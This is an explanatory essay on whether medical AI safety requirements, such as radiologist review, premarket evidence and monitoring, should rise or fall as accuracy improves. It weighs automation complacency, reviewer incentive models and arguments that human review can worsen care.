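# Whether safety requirements for medical AI should rise or fall as it becomes more accurate

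## Accuracy, undetected errors and the kinds of safety requirement

Medical AI is software that uses machine learning to interpret patient data, such as scans, test results or clinical notes, and then advises a clinician or acts on the result itself. Hospitals and regulators attach conditions to its use. A developer may have to test the system before selling it, or a doctor may have to check each output before it affects a patient. These conditions exist because the software makes mistakes. Fewer mistakes could be a reason to loosen them, but people may check a system less when it is nearly always right, and so catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. Researchers, clinicians and regulators disagree about whether safety requirements should rise or fall as accuracy improves.

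Between November 2023 and April 2024, a 12-hospital academic health system in the United States ran an AI model that drafted a report on each X-ray within seconds of the scan. A limited group of radiologists could open the draft, check it against the image, edit it and sign it. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 reports produced this way with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written earlier without the model. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Colleagues of these radiologists rated a sample of 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy.

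Companies are now turning this arrangement into products. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, June 2026) describes a planned feature that would write preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced European certification for software that helps draft reports on CT scans, though it cannot yet sell that product in the United States. The company says the physician still reviews the whole scan and remains responsible for the diagnosis.

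Suppose the next version of such a model makes half as many mistakes. The hospital could keep requiring radiologists to examine every image fully, let them skim the drafts, or send out some reports unread. The regulator could ask for more evidence or less. Which of these is safest depends on what the mistakes are and who catches them.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

The error rate, p, is the share of an AI system's outputs that are wrong, and accuracy is the share that are right. Measuring either requires deciding what counts as wrong. In the X-ray study, the radiologists' edits to a typical draft chest report amounted to 31% of its word count, but this isn't an error rate because it includes rephrased sentences as well as corrected diagnoses.

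The right answer can also be uncertain. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in bone marrow. The diagnosis depends partly on whether these cells make up at least 10% of the marrow, but experienced specialists disagree about how to classify borderline cells. A model that scores 94% on such images matches one set of expert labels 94% of the time, which doesn't establish that it is right about 94% of patients.

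Two further measures distinguish between kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system correctly identifies, so low sensitivity means missed disease. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system correctly clears, so low specificity means false alarms.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model's drafts could flag urgent, unexpected cases of pneumothorax, a condition in which air leaks into the space around the lung and can collapse it. The flagging system ran on 97,651 X-rays without showing its alerts to clinicians. Only 33 of the images met the criteria for an urgent case. The system flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%, and its specificity was 99.9%. It also flagged 54 images that did not meet the criteria, although more than half of these did show a pneumothorax. Together with the 9 missed cases, that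 makes 63 errors, an accuracy of about 99.94%.

A program that never flagged anything would have made only 33 errors on the same images. Its accuracy would have been 99.97%, higher than that of the working system, and it would have found no one. The arithmetic behind this is general. If π is the share of patients who have the condition, then

p = π × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

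When the condition is rare, π is small, so missed cases add little to the overall error rate. That rate can therefore fall because the system raises fewer false alarms, even if it misses as much disease as before or more.

The count also doesn't show how bad each error is. In the X-ray study, the radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain, so these misses were probably milder than the word "missed" suggests. But Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a skin disease classifier that beat clinicians across a range of test cases yet missed more malignant disease than they did. Average accuracy can hide the same problem within a single disease. Gitau points out that a model might do well on typical plasma cells but fail on the abnormal forms most common in aggressive myeloma, where the right answer matters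 most for treatment.

### Advice, autonomous action and four kinds of requirement

How an error affects a patient also depends on the system's role. Clinical decision support software gives clinicians advice, alerts or risk scores about a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised the boundaries of this category in January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The full text, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), exempts some of this software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that summarises a radiologist's findings, but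 a program that derives the findings from the X-ray remains a regulated device.

Autonomous AI is AI whose output takes effect without a clinician approving each case. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale of autonomy that the FDA proposed in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. The scale starts with plain information, such as a heart disease risk score, and moves to information that pushes the user towards an action, such as going to an emergency department, then to action under a clinician's supervision, and finally to fully autonomous action. The FDA paper rates the consequence of a wrong output on a separate scale. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without a doctor's approval ranks lower on that second scale than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without that approval, though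 both are fully autonomous.

A safety requirement, then, is a condition for using a system, and there are four main kinds:

- Evidence before use: the developer has to show how the system performs, for example by running it on past X-rays or in a clinical trial.
- Human review during use: a person has to check an output before it takes effect, as the radiologist does before signing.
- Monitoring after release: the developer or hospital has to keep measuring performance, for example by having independent doctors re-read a sample of reports.
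- Limits on tasks: the system may work only on certain patients, images or decisions.

Safety requirements need not all rise or fall together, though people often speak of regulation as simply "stricter" or "looser". In its August paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about these devices and rely more on monitoring once they are in use. That would lower the requirement for premarket evidence and raise the one for monitoring. The FDA's web page for the paper describes it as a basis for discussion that proposes no change of policy. A hospital could make a similar exchange by dropping human review for one narrow class of X-rays while auditing that class more heavily. Anyone who argues that requirements should rise or fall as AI becomes more accurate therefore has to say which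 requirements.

### How people come to miss errors

Human review works only if the reviewer notices errors. Psychologists have studied missed errors since long before medical AI, largely in aviation, and three of their terms recur in the debate.

Over-reliance means following or trusting a system more than its performance on the case at hand warrants. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the field, treated complacency and bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. It found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring the machine, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

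Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a radiologist who sees no pneumothorax flag looks less closely and misses the collapsed lung. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by calling a surgical team about a pneumothorax that is not there.

It is hard to say when reduced checking is a fault. According to Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of complacency have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, does so less than some norm requires, and performance fails as a result. Some researchers infer complacency only after an error has slipped through, which Merritt and colleagues consider somewhat circular. Others compare the person's rate of checking with an optimal rate. By that standard,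 a busy radiologist who spends less time on drafts that are almost never wrong may be using attention sensibly, even though some errors will get through. The optimal rate depends on how often the system errs and how much harm its errors cause, and the dispute over safety requirements is partly about how much checking should be the norm.

Some errors are also harder to see than others. *Omission* and *commission* can describe the AI's output as well as the person's response to it. In a discussion of legal AI, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) contrasts an invented citation, which a lawyer can look up, with a missing precedent, which nothing in the document points to. The lawyer can find the missing precedent only by redoing the research. Similarly, if a draft X-ray report leaves out a fracture, proofreading the text cannot reveal it, and the radiologist has to read the image afresh.

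The evidence from medicine does not quite fit this argument's prediction. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as objective errors, but only about a quarter to a third of each.

### Counting the errors that get through

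The detection rate, written d, is the share of the AI's errors that a person catches before they take effect. An undetected error is one that no one catches before it affects a patient. For N cases, the AI makes N × p errors, and a share 1 − d of them gets through. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on institutions that must review growing amounts of AI output, uses this product to count undetected errors. Multiplying it by s, the average severity of the errors that get through, turns the count into harm:

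expected harm from undetected errors = N × p × (1 − d) × s

The formula shows how a more accurate system could do more damage. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume 100,000 cases.

| | Older system | More accurate system | Very accurate system, no one checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 2% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Errors the AI makes | 2,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 50% | 0% |
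| Errors people catch | 1,600 | 500 | 0 |
| Undetected errors | 400 | 500 | 300 |

The more accurate system makes half as many errors as the older one, but people miss 50% of them instead of 20%, so 100 more errors reach patients. If people caught 60% of the newer system's errors, the same number would reach patients as with the older system, because people would miss twice the share (40% instead of 20%) of half as many errors.

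A hospital might not notice the change. Naito observes that institutions respond to the errors they see, which number N × p × d. In this example, visible errors fall from 1,600 to 500, so the hospital would see a large improvement in its records even though undetected errors had risen by a quarter.

This effect has a limit, because detection cannot fall below zero. If reviewers catch nothing, the number of undetected errors is N × p for the new system. So if the new error rate is below the old value of p × (1 − d), fewer errors go undetected than before, however careless the reviewers become. For the older system in the table, that threshold is 2% × 20%, or 0.4%. A new system with an error rate of 0.3% would leave 300 errors undetected with no checking, compared with 400 for the older system when reviewers caught four in five.

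The threshold depends heavily on how good the reviewers were with the older system. If they caught 95% of its errors, the new error rate would have to fall below 0.1% to guarantee fewer undetected errors however much their attention dropped. If they caught only 30%, which is within the range that Biro and colleagues measured, any rate below 1.4% would be enough. Halving the error rate always reduces undetected errors if reviewers were already missing more than half of them. The worry that accuracy makes reviewers careless therefore applies most where human review has been working well.

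This guarantee holds only while volume and severity stay fixed. If the 0.3% system's remaining errors were on average over a third more severe than those that got through before, total harm would rise even though there were fewer of them. That could happen if developers removed the easy, minor mistakes first and left the rare and dangerous ones.

An increase in the number of cases can also cancel the gain from better accuracy. In Naito's example, AI makes applications easier to produce, so a review agency receives three times as many. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. Naito exempts diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from his argument because a hospital controls its own caseload. That exemption would weaken if cheap automated readings led doctors to order many more scans, although more patients would then also benefit from a reading.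 The formula also omits the harm from wrongful overrides, in which a person replaces a correct AI output with a wrong one.

People who accept this arithmetic draw different conclusions from it because they expect different values for d and s and give different weight to what the formula omits. Those who favour stricter requirements argue that rarer errors are harder to catch and that growing trust leaves patients more exposed to the errors that remain. Those who favour lighter requirements reply that better models harm fewer people, and that checks which add little safety delay care and lead to deaths. A third group would base requirements on how much damage a wrong output could do and how heavily people rely on it, rather than on accuracy.

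## The case for stricter requirements as accuracy improves

Advocates of stricter requirements argue that as a medical AI system improves, clinicians check its outputs less carefully because they find errors less often. Meanwhile, the system's good record persuades hospitals to use it for more patients and more serious decisions. Each remaining error is then more likely to reach a patient and, when it does, to cause serious harm. Expected harm can therefore rise even as the error rate falls. People who accept every step of this argument conclude that a hospital adopting a more accurate system should strengthen human review and monitoring, or limit the system's tasks, because clinicians won't stay as attentive on their own.

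Few writers defend every step. Most supply one or two, and most have factories or offices in mind rather than hospitals.

### From control rooms to contracts

The idea is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants that ran automatically while an operator watched for faults. She observed that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is working. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators also will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

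Bainbridge's second concern was that operators who rarely control the plant lose the skill to do so. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and the task is harder than normal. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. This is an early version of the claim that a safety requirement should rise with reliability, though it concerns training rather than checking.

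Her point about watching carries over to radiology only in part. A radiologist with a stack of AI drafts has an image to read in every case, which is different from staring at a dial that never moves. The point about skill carries over more directly. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on preserving people's ability to take over from AI, expresses it as a formula, which it credits to Singh and colleagues. Workers gain skill at a rate φ when they work through cases on which the AI fails, and lose it at a rate γ on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work through a share h of all cases themselves:

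h = γ / (φp + γ)

If workers learn ten times as fast as they forget, they must work through half of all cases when the AI's error rate is 10%, and 91% of cases when it is 1%. The paper treats radiology as the extreme case because its AI is good, and concludes that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the AI.

That figure assumes that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. The paper relaxes this assumption and finds that the effect disappears only if people learn as much from a correct output as from a failure. But the effect can become very small well before that point. If people learn half as much from a correct output, the required share in the same example rises only from 15% to 17%. A radiologist plausibly learns a good deal from a normal scan that the AI also read as normal, so the direction of this result is more certain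 than its size.

*The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, a 2025 paper by Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, treats reviewers' attention as a matter of pay. It argues that even without boredom or bias, a rational worker can see that careful review will rarely find an error, and so puts in less effort unless the employer pays more for it. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

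According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm might rationally respond to this by delaying the better AI, using it without oversight and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The firm may do any of these even when an attentive person working with the better AI would produce the best results.

### The price of a careful reviewer

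Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse the problem with a model simple enough to work through by hand. An AI system produces a wrong output with probability p. A reviewer chooses how much effort, e, to put into checking, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the functions they use for illustration, the reviewer corrects a share e of the AI's errors, so e is also the detection rate. The effort costs the reviewer e²/2, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. The employer cannot see the effort. Suppose it pays R for every correct final output.

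A final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error, which happens with probability p(1 − e). The reviewer's expected gain per case is therefore

R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

A small increase in effort raises expected pay at the rate pR and raises the cost of effort at the rate e. The reviewer stops where the two are equal:

e = pR

If pR is above 1, the reviewer makes the maximum effort. To keep the reviewer catching half of the AI's errors, the employer must pay R = 5 when the error rate is 10% and R = 50 when it is 1%.

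This is expensive because the employer pays for every correct output, including those that would have been correct without checking. In 1,000 cases at a 10% error rate, the employer pays 4,750 and the reviewer catches 50 errors, a cost of 95 per error caught. At a 1% error rate, the employer pays 49,750 and the reviewer catches 5, a cost of 9,950 per error caught, or about a hundred times as much.

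Yin and colleagues prove two results. The first covers any scheme in which pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, including schemes that check only a random sample. If the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the expected pay needed to keep effort above a fixed level grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. The second covers every scheme that depends only on observed accuracy, such as a bonus for a high average score. The pay needed still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the guaranteed minimum grows much more slowly. For a reviewer indifferent to risk, that minimum is proportional to log(1/p), which only doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

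The proof of the second result requires one pay rule to work at every error rate, but a hospital that knows its system's error rate can adjust the rule. It could, for example, pay only a bonus for each batch without errors, and lengthen the batches as the AI improves. In the simple model with a 1% error rate, a bonus of about 82 for 100 flawless cases is enough to keep the reviewer catching half the errors. The average cost is about 0.5 per case, compared with almost 50 under the linear scheme. Such a bonus is hard to run, because the hospital would have to establish the right answer in all 100 cases. Still, the theorem doesn't rule out every affordable scheme that rewards accuracy. Yin and colleagues instead propose paying reviewers for catching sentinel cases, whose frequency the employer controls.

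The model also lets the employer reward reviewers but not fine them. Clinicians, however, face malpractice claims and professional discipline, which work somewhat like fines. Losing 50 for each undetected error gives a reviewer the same incentive, e = pR, as gaining 50 for each correct output. But at a 1% error rate and a detection rate of one half, the expected penalty is 0.25 per case, and adding 0.375 per case to the reviewer's salary would make up for both the penalties and the effort. Liability can therefore make vigilance far cheaper for the hospital than it is under the linear scheme.

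Holding reviewers liable for missed errors doesn't stop their vigilance from declining as AI becomes more accurate. The penalty for a missed error must grow tenfold to sustain the same effort when errors become ten times rarer, but courts set damages mainly by the patient's injury, not by how rarely the AI fails. In a model with the penalty fixed at 5, the reviewer catches 50% of errors when the AI's error rate is 10%, but only 5% when it is 1%.

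A radiologist may examine every image fully out of professional duty, however small the chance of finding an AI error. This motive doesn't weaken as AI errors become rarer, and the model leaves it out. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative asserts that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it offers this as advice to managers and cites no measurements of clinicians. Experiments on vigilance are a better guide to whether duty can sustain attention.

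### When checking stops altogether

In Yin and colleagues' simple example, a reviewer's effort falls as the AI improves but never reaches zero. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes conditions under which effort does reach zero. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. The worker gains from success and loses from failure, so the model includes personal liability from the start.

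Checking begins only if the first bit of effort is worth its cost:

p × B × a > c

Here B is the value to the worker of finding an error and redoing the task, a is how quickly the first bit of effort finds errors, and c is how burdensome that effort is. With the paper's illustrative stakes, a good checker might have B = 8.5, a = 2 and c = 1. This worker stops checking once the AI's error rate falls below about 6%. If liability made the stakes ten times as large, the same worker would keep checking until the error rate fell to about 0.5%. Larger penalties lower the error rate at which checking stops, but as long as even the first bit of effort is a burden, workers will stop checking a sufficiently accurate AI.

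Workers also differ in their ability to spot the AI's errors (*a*). Two workers with nearly the same ability can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so only one of them checks. The difference in safety between them is small, because a worker just above the threshold checks very little.

The abrupt change in the model happens when people stop doing the task by hand. In the paper's example, a worker succeeds in 75% of tasks and the AI in 65%, and success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. Doing the task by hand is therefore worth 1.4 units more than using the AI's output (10% of 14), so a worker will do it if it takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. If a better AI succeeds in 70% of tasks, manual work is worth only 0.7 units more, and the same worker hands the task over. If that worker is also poor at spotting AI errors, checking the output isn't worthwhile either, so the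 improvement in the AI lowers the success rate from 75% to 70%.

This example helps the case for stricter requirements because the loss occurs even though nobody is careless or mistaken about the AI. Staff already know how accurate the system is, so a hospital could not prevent the loss by telling them. It would have to require manual work or, if it can observe checking, reward it directly. But the loss occurs only while the AI is less accurate than the person it replaces. Once the AI succeeds in more than 75% of tasks, delegating to it without checking produces better results than the worker would alone.

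Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases, counting a reading as successful only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician succeeded in 17 cases alone, the AI in 14, and the clinician with the AI's help in 15. The AI's help cut the clinician's reading time by about a third. From these results, they infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. The estimate depends on the single case by which the assisted clinician outperformed the AI, and they present the exercise as a demonstration of how to set the model's parameters, not as a test of its predictions.

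### More cases, and graver ones

The next step in the argument is that success leads to wider use. Naito, whose example of a flooded review agency showed that volume can outgrow accuracy, begins with a limit on time. Careful review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L is the time a proper review of each one takes, and C is the time that reviewers have. Beyond that limit, some outputs go unread or each gets less attention, and the detection rate falls. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promoted examiners get fewer hours per application. They then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid.

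He argues that AI output can grow by a percentage each year, while hiring adds a roughly fixed amount of capacity. If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Greater accuracy doesn't remove the problem, because it lowers p without slowing the growth of V, and may even speed that growth. It also doesn't remove the work that follows an accepted output, such as revising a treatment plan.

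Naito (2026) first made a stronger claim in *The Supervision Paradox*, a paper from March. He argued that liability stays with humans and human attention has a biological ceiling, while economic pressure keeps increasing AI output. He concluded that autonomous use of generative AI will shrink as its capability grows in fields where errors can cause large losses, and that limiting output is the only way to bound the expected loss. He also proposed that people who read a lot of fluent AI text come to treat its patterns as normal, so even attentive reviewers notice fewer errors. He presented this as a conditional argument and did not test it on reviewers.

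*Flow-by-Flow* treats limits on volume as a way to gain time and calls the inequality above an uncalibrated hypothesis. It restricts its argument to fields where anyone can submit work, so it exempts diagnosis by a fixed medical staff.

The time limit can still matter inside a hospital. In the 12-hospital study, AI drafts saved enough time for radiologists to sign about 18% more reports in the same hours. A hospital can leave that time for careful reading or fill it with extra reports. If it fills the time and expects further savings from each new version, L can fall below what a proper check needs, even without a flood from outside. The hospital chooses whether this happens, so a minimum reading time or a cap on daily reports could prevent it.

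Some critics object that weak oversight is acceptable if AI errs less often than people. Naito replies that the absolute number of serious failures is what matters in fields where failures cause heavy losses. That standard fits a regulator whose extra approvals bring little benefit, but it fits medicine less well because additional scans also help patients. A hospital that reads twice as many scans at the same error rate makes twice as many errors, but its patients may still be better off.

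The claim that AI will receive more serious cases has the least support, and it does not follow from any of these models. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi cite experiments in which people relied more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. Those experiments are evidence about how individuals use a system they already have, but hospitals and regulators decide whether a system moves from flagging a collapsed lung to acting on the finding without approval.

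### Costlier vigilance and greater harm

Even if every earlier step holds, less checking need not mean more harm. Yin and colleagues' simple model shows why. Suppose R stays at 5 however accurate the AI becomes, so that the detection rate is 5p. Over 10,000 cases, the results are:

| AI error rate (p) | Errors the AI makes | Detection rate (d) | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 100% | 0 |
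| 10% | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 5% | 500 | 25% | 375 |
| 1% | 100 | 5% | 95 |

The argument for stricter requirements holds when the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, because 500 errors reach patients where none did before. Below 10%, further improvement makes patients safer, even though reviewers are giving up on checking. Harm peaks when reviewers catch half of the errors. At an error rate of 1%, they catch almost nothing and the contracting paradox is most severe, but fewer errors reach patients than at 5% or 10%.

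Patients would be worse off moving from the top row, a mediocre system with excellent reviewers, to an excellent system with inattentive ones, because 95 errors would get through instead of none. The zero comes from the model's assumption that reviewers making a full effort catch every error, which no human reviewer does. If reviewers caught 95% of the old system's errors, 100 would get through, and the new system would be slightly safer.

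In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They model a worker who divides limited time between taking more care over each project and completing more projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI raises the total output of successful work, even though the worker puts less effort into each project. If the worker overestimates the AI, total output can fall over some range as the AI improves, because the worker reduces effort too much. If the worker underestimates the AI, output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly.

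On this account, it can be sensible for people to put in less effort when a tool improves, and the danger is misplaced confidence. That would support requiring hospitals to make sure clinicians know how often the system fails and on which patients, which is a narrower requirement than more checking of everything. However, Qi and Wang count successful projects, and in medicine one failure can matter more than several successes. If a radiologist spends less time on each image and reads several more normal X-rays correctly but misses a collapsed lung, the extra correct readings don't make up for the miss.

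## The case for lighter requirements as accuracy improves

Advocates of lighter requirements compare AI with the care patients receive without it, which also has errors. If a new system makes fewer errors, a hospital or regulator that delays it for further checks leaves patients with worse care in the meantime. Human review can also do harm, because a reviewer who changes a correct output makes the result worse. Both harms grow as AI improves. Patients lose more by waiting for a better system, and reviewers have fewer errors to correct because more of the outputs they might change are already right.

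### The cost of waiting

An early statement of this argument concerned driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated road deaths under a permissive rule and stricter ones. The permissive rule would allow the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than American drivers, and the stricter rules once they were 75% or 90% safer, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

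RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of 500 scenarios for introducing self-driving cars. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020 and improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every scenario and over the near term in most.

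This result depends partly on the assumption that cars learn from the miles they drive, so releasing them early speeds up their improvement. That assumption applies imperfectly to medicine, because an X-ray model improves through use only if someone records the right answers and the developer retrains it.

Delaying the adoption of a more accurate system causes extra errors even if nothing would be learned from using it. In a hypothetical hospital that sees 100,000 cases a year, existing care gets 5% wrong. Each year of delay means 1,000 extra errors if an AI system would get 4% wrong, and 4,000 if it would get 1% wrong. Waiting for the developer to reach 0.5% doesn't help, because the hospital can adopt the current version now and upgrade later.

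A better reason to wait is that the system may be worse than it looks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it gets 15% of real cases wrong instead of 1%. Adopting it at once still prevents 2,600 errors in the first year on average (90% of the 4,000 prevented by a good system, minus 10% of the 10,000 added by a bad one). A year-long trial would expose a bad system but delay a good one by a year. If nobody would notice the flaw after release, the trial prevents more errors over any period longer than about three and a half years. If monitoring would expose the flaw within a year, immediate adoption prevents more errors over any period. The case against delay is therefore strongest where monitoring is good, so it supports replacing the trial requirement with a monitoring requirement.

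The argument also needs a measured baseline for human error. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania. They cite studies finding that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that a geriatric guideline lists as inappropriate. But these figures don't give the error rate for any particular task an AI might take over. Emanuel said in an interview, *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), that the rate of misdiagnosis is high but that nobody knows exactly how high.

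For some patients, the alternative to AI is no care. Axios reports that supporters of clinical AI point to the many Americans who have no access to a licensed professional. A system that would be a poor substitute for a good doctor could still help someone who cannot get an appointment.

Kalra herself put the right threshold for releasing autonomous cars somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the most deaths of all. Her spouse was then president of a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work. Emanuel expects a similar backlash in medicine, since people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine".

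### When review makes results worse

Kalra and Groves wrote about when to release a system, but a separate argument is about what people do with its outputs after release. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a lump on a thyroid ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to unnecessary treatment, and overriding it could leave a cancer untreated. When deciding, the doctor cannot know whether an override would correct an error or create one.

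Over many cases, it is possible to count both. Review of N outputs catches N × p × d errors. It also spoils N × (1 − p) × f correct outputs, where f is the rate of wrongful overrides. If a caught error and a spoiled output matter equally, review helps only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f

Take a reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors (d = 50%) and spoils 2% of its correct outputs (f = 2%). For every 100 outputs, the results are:

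| AI error rate (p) | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1.8 | 74% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.98 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 2.0 | 2% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When the AI errs in 10% of cases, review removes about three more errors than it adds, but at 1% it adds about one and a half more than it removes. Review starts to add more errors than it removes when the AI's error rate falls below about 3.8%. Emanuel was describing the bottom row when he told Southwick that doctors correcting an AI that is right "99.9% of the time" can also introduce errors, and that this becomes more likely as AI improves.

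To meet this condition at an error rate of 10%, reviewers must be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. At 1% they must be more than 99 times as likely, and at 0.1%, more than 999 times. The reviewer in the table is 25 times as likely, which is enough only at the 10% error rate.

The conclusion can reverse if the errors that review catches are more harmful than the ones it introduces. At an error rate of 1%, the caught errors must be on average more than about four times as harmful (1.98 ÷ 0.5) for review to do more good than harm. At 0.1%, they must be about 40 times as harmful. A ratio of four is plausible if a radiologist catches collapsed lungs that the AI missed, while most of the wrongful overrides add a doubtful finding that leads to a repeat scan. If the radiologist instead deletes correct reports of collapsed lungs, the two kinds of error are equally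 serious, and review does more harm than good.

A hospital could also keep review but make overrides harder. In the table's middle row, the reviewer changes only about 2.5 of every 100 outputs. Having a second radiologist check just those cases would take little time and could prevent many of the mistaken changes.

The arithmetic holds f fixed, but f and d probably move together. Reviewers who have stopped looking, as proponents of stricter requirements predict, rarely override anything, so they catch few errors, spoil few correct outputs, and mostly waste their time. Reviewers who distrust the AI override it often, so they catch more errors but also spoil more correct outputs. Researchers call this distrust algorithm aversion, and about 75% of studies on the topic have found it, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). People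 override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and highly trained experts do so most. A hospital can have both complacency and excessive overriding, but the same reviewer is unlikely to show both on the same case.

Review time matters even when f is zero. Radiologists in the 12-hospital study spent 160 seconds on each AI-drafted report. At that rate, a radiologist who catches half of the errors spends about 53 minutes per caught error when the AI's error rate is 10%, and nearly nine hours when it is 1%. If other patients are waiting for scans or results, those hours delay their treatment.

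### The JAMA Perspective

Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla took this reasoning furthest in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a Perspective published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, it is also better than a doctor working with AI. On that view, they write, "as AI improves, having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care".

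They apply this to five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

Medical Economics reports several studies behind the claim. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians gave AMIE, a Google system, favourable ratings for drawing out patients' complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists scored 15.9% on a subset of 302. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases and spent 19.1% less on tests, though the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

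These results support a different argument from Emanuel's remark about 99.9% accuracy. If a system is right 60% of the time, the reviewer in the table would catch 20 of the 40 errors in every 100 outputs and spoil only 1.2 of the 60 correct ones. Review would do more harm than good only if the reviewers were much worse at telling right from wrong, which is plausible when doctors alone get so few of these cases right. A hospital could respond by finding better reviewers, such as specialists with time to consult the literature. That would help less when AI errors are very rare, because even good reviewers may then do more harm than good.

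The evidence closest to ordinary practice comes from 461 real patient visits. The AI's treatment recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of them and the physicians' in 67.1%, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). Emanuel and Baker-Butler emphasise that the physicians had access to the AI's recommendations. If the physicians had started from those recommendations, they would have had to replace at least 13% of the optimal ones with worse choices to score ten points lower, which is more than six times the rate assumed in the table. But some physicians may not have read the recommendations, so the real wrongful override rate could be much lower.

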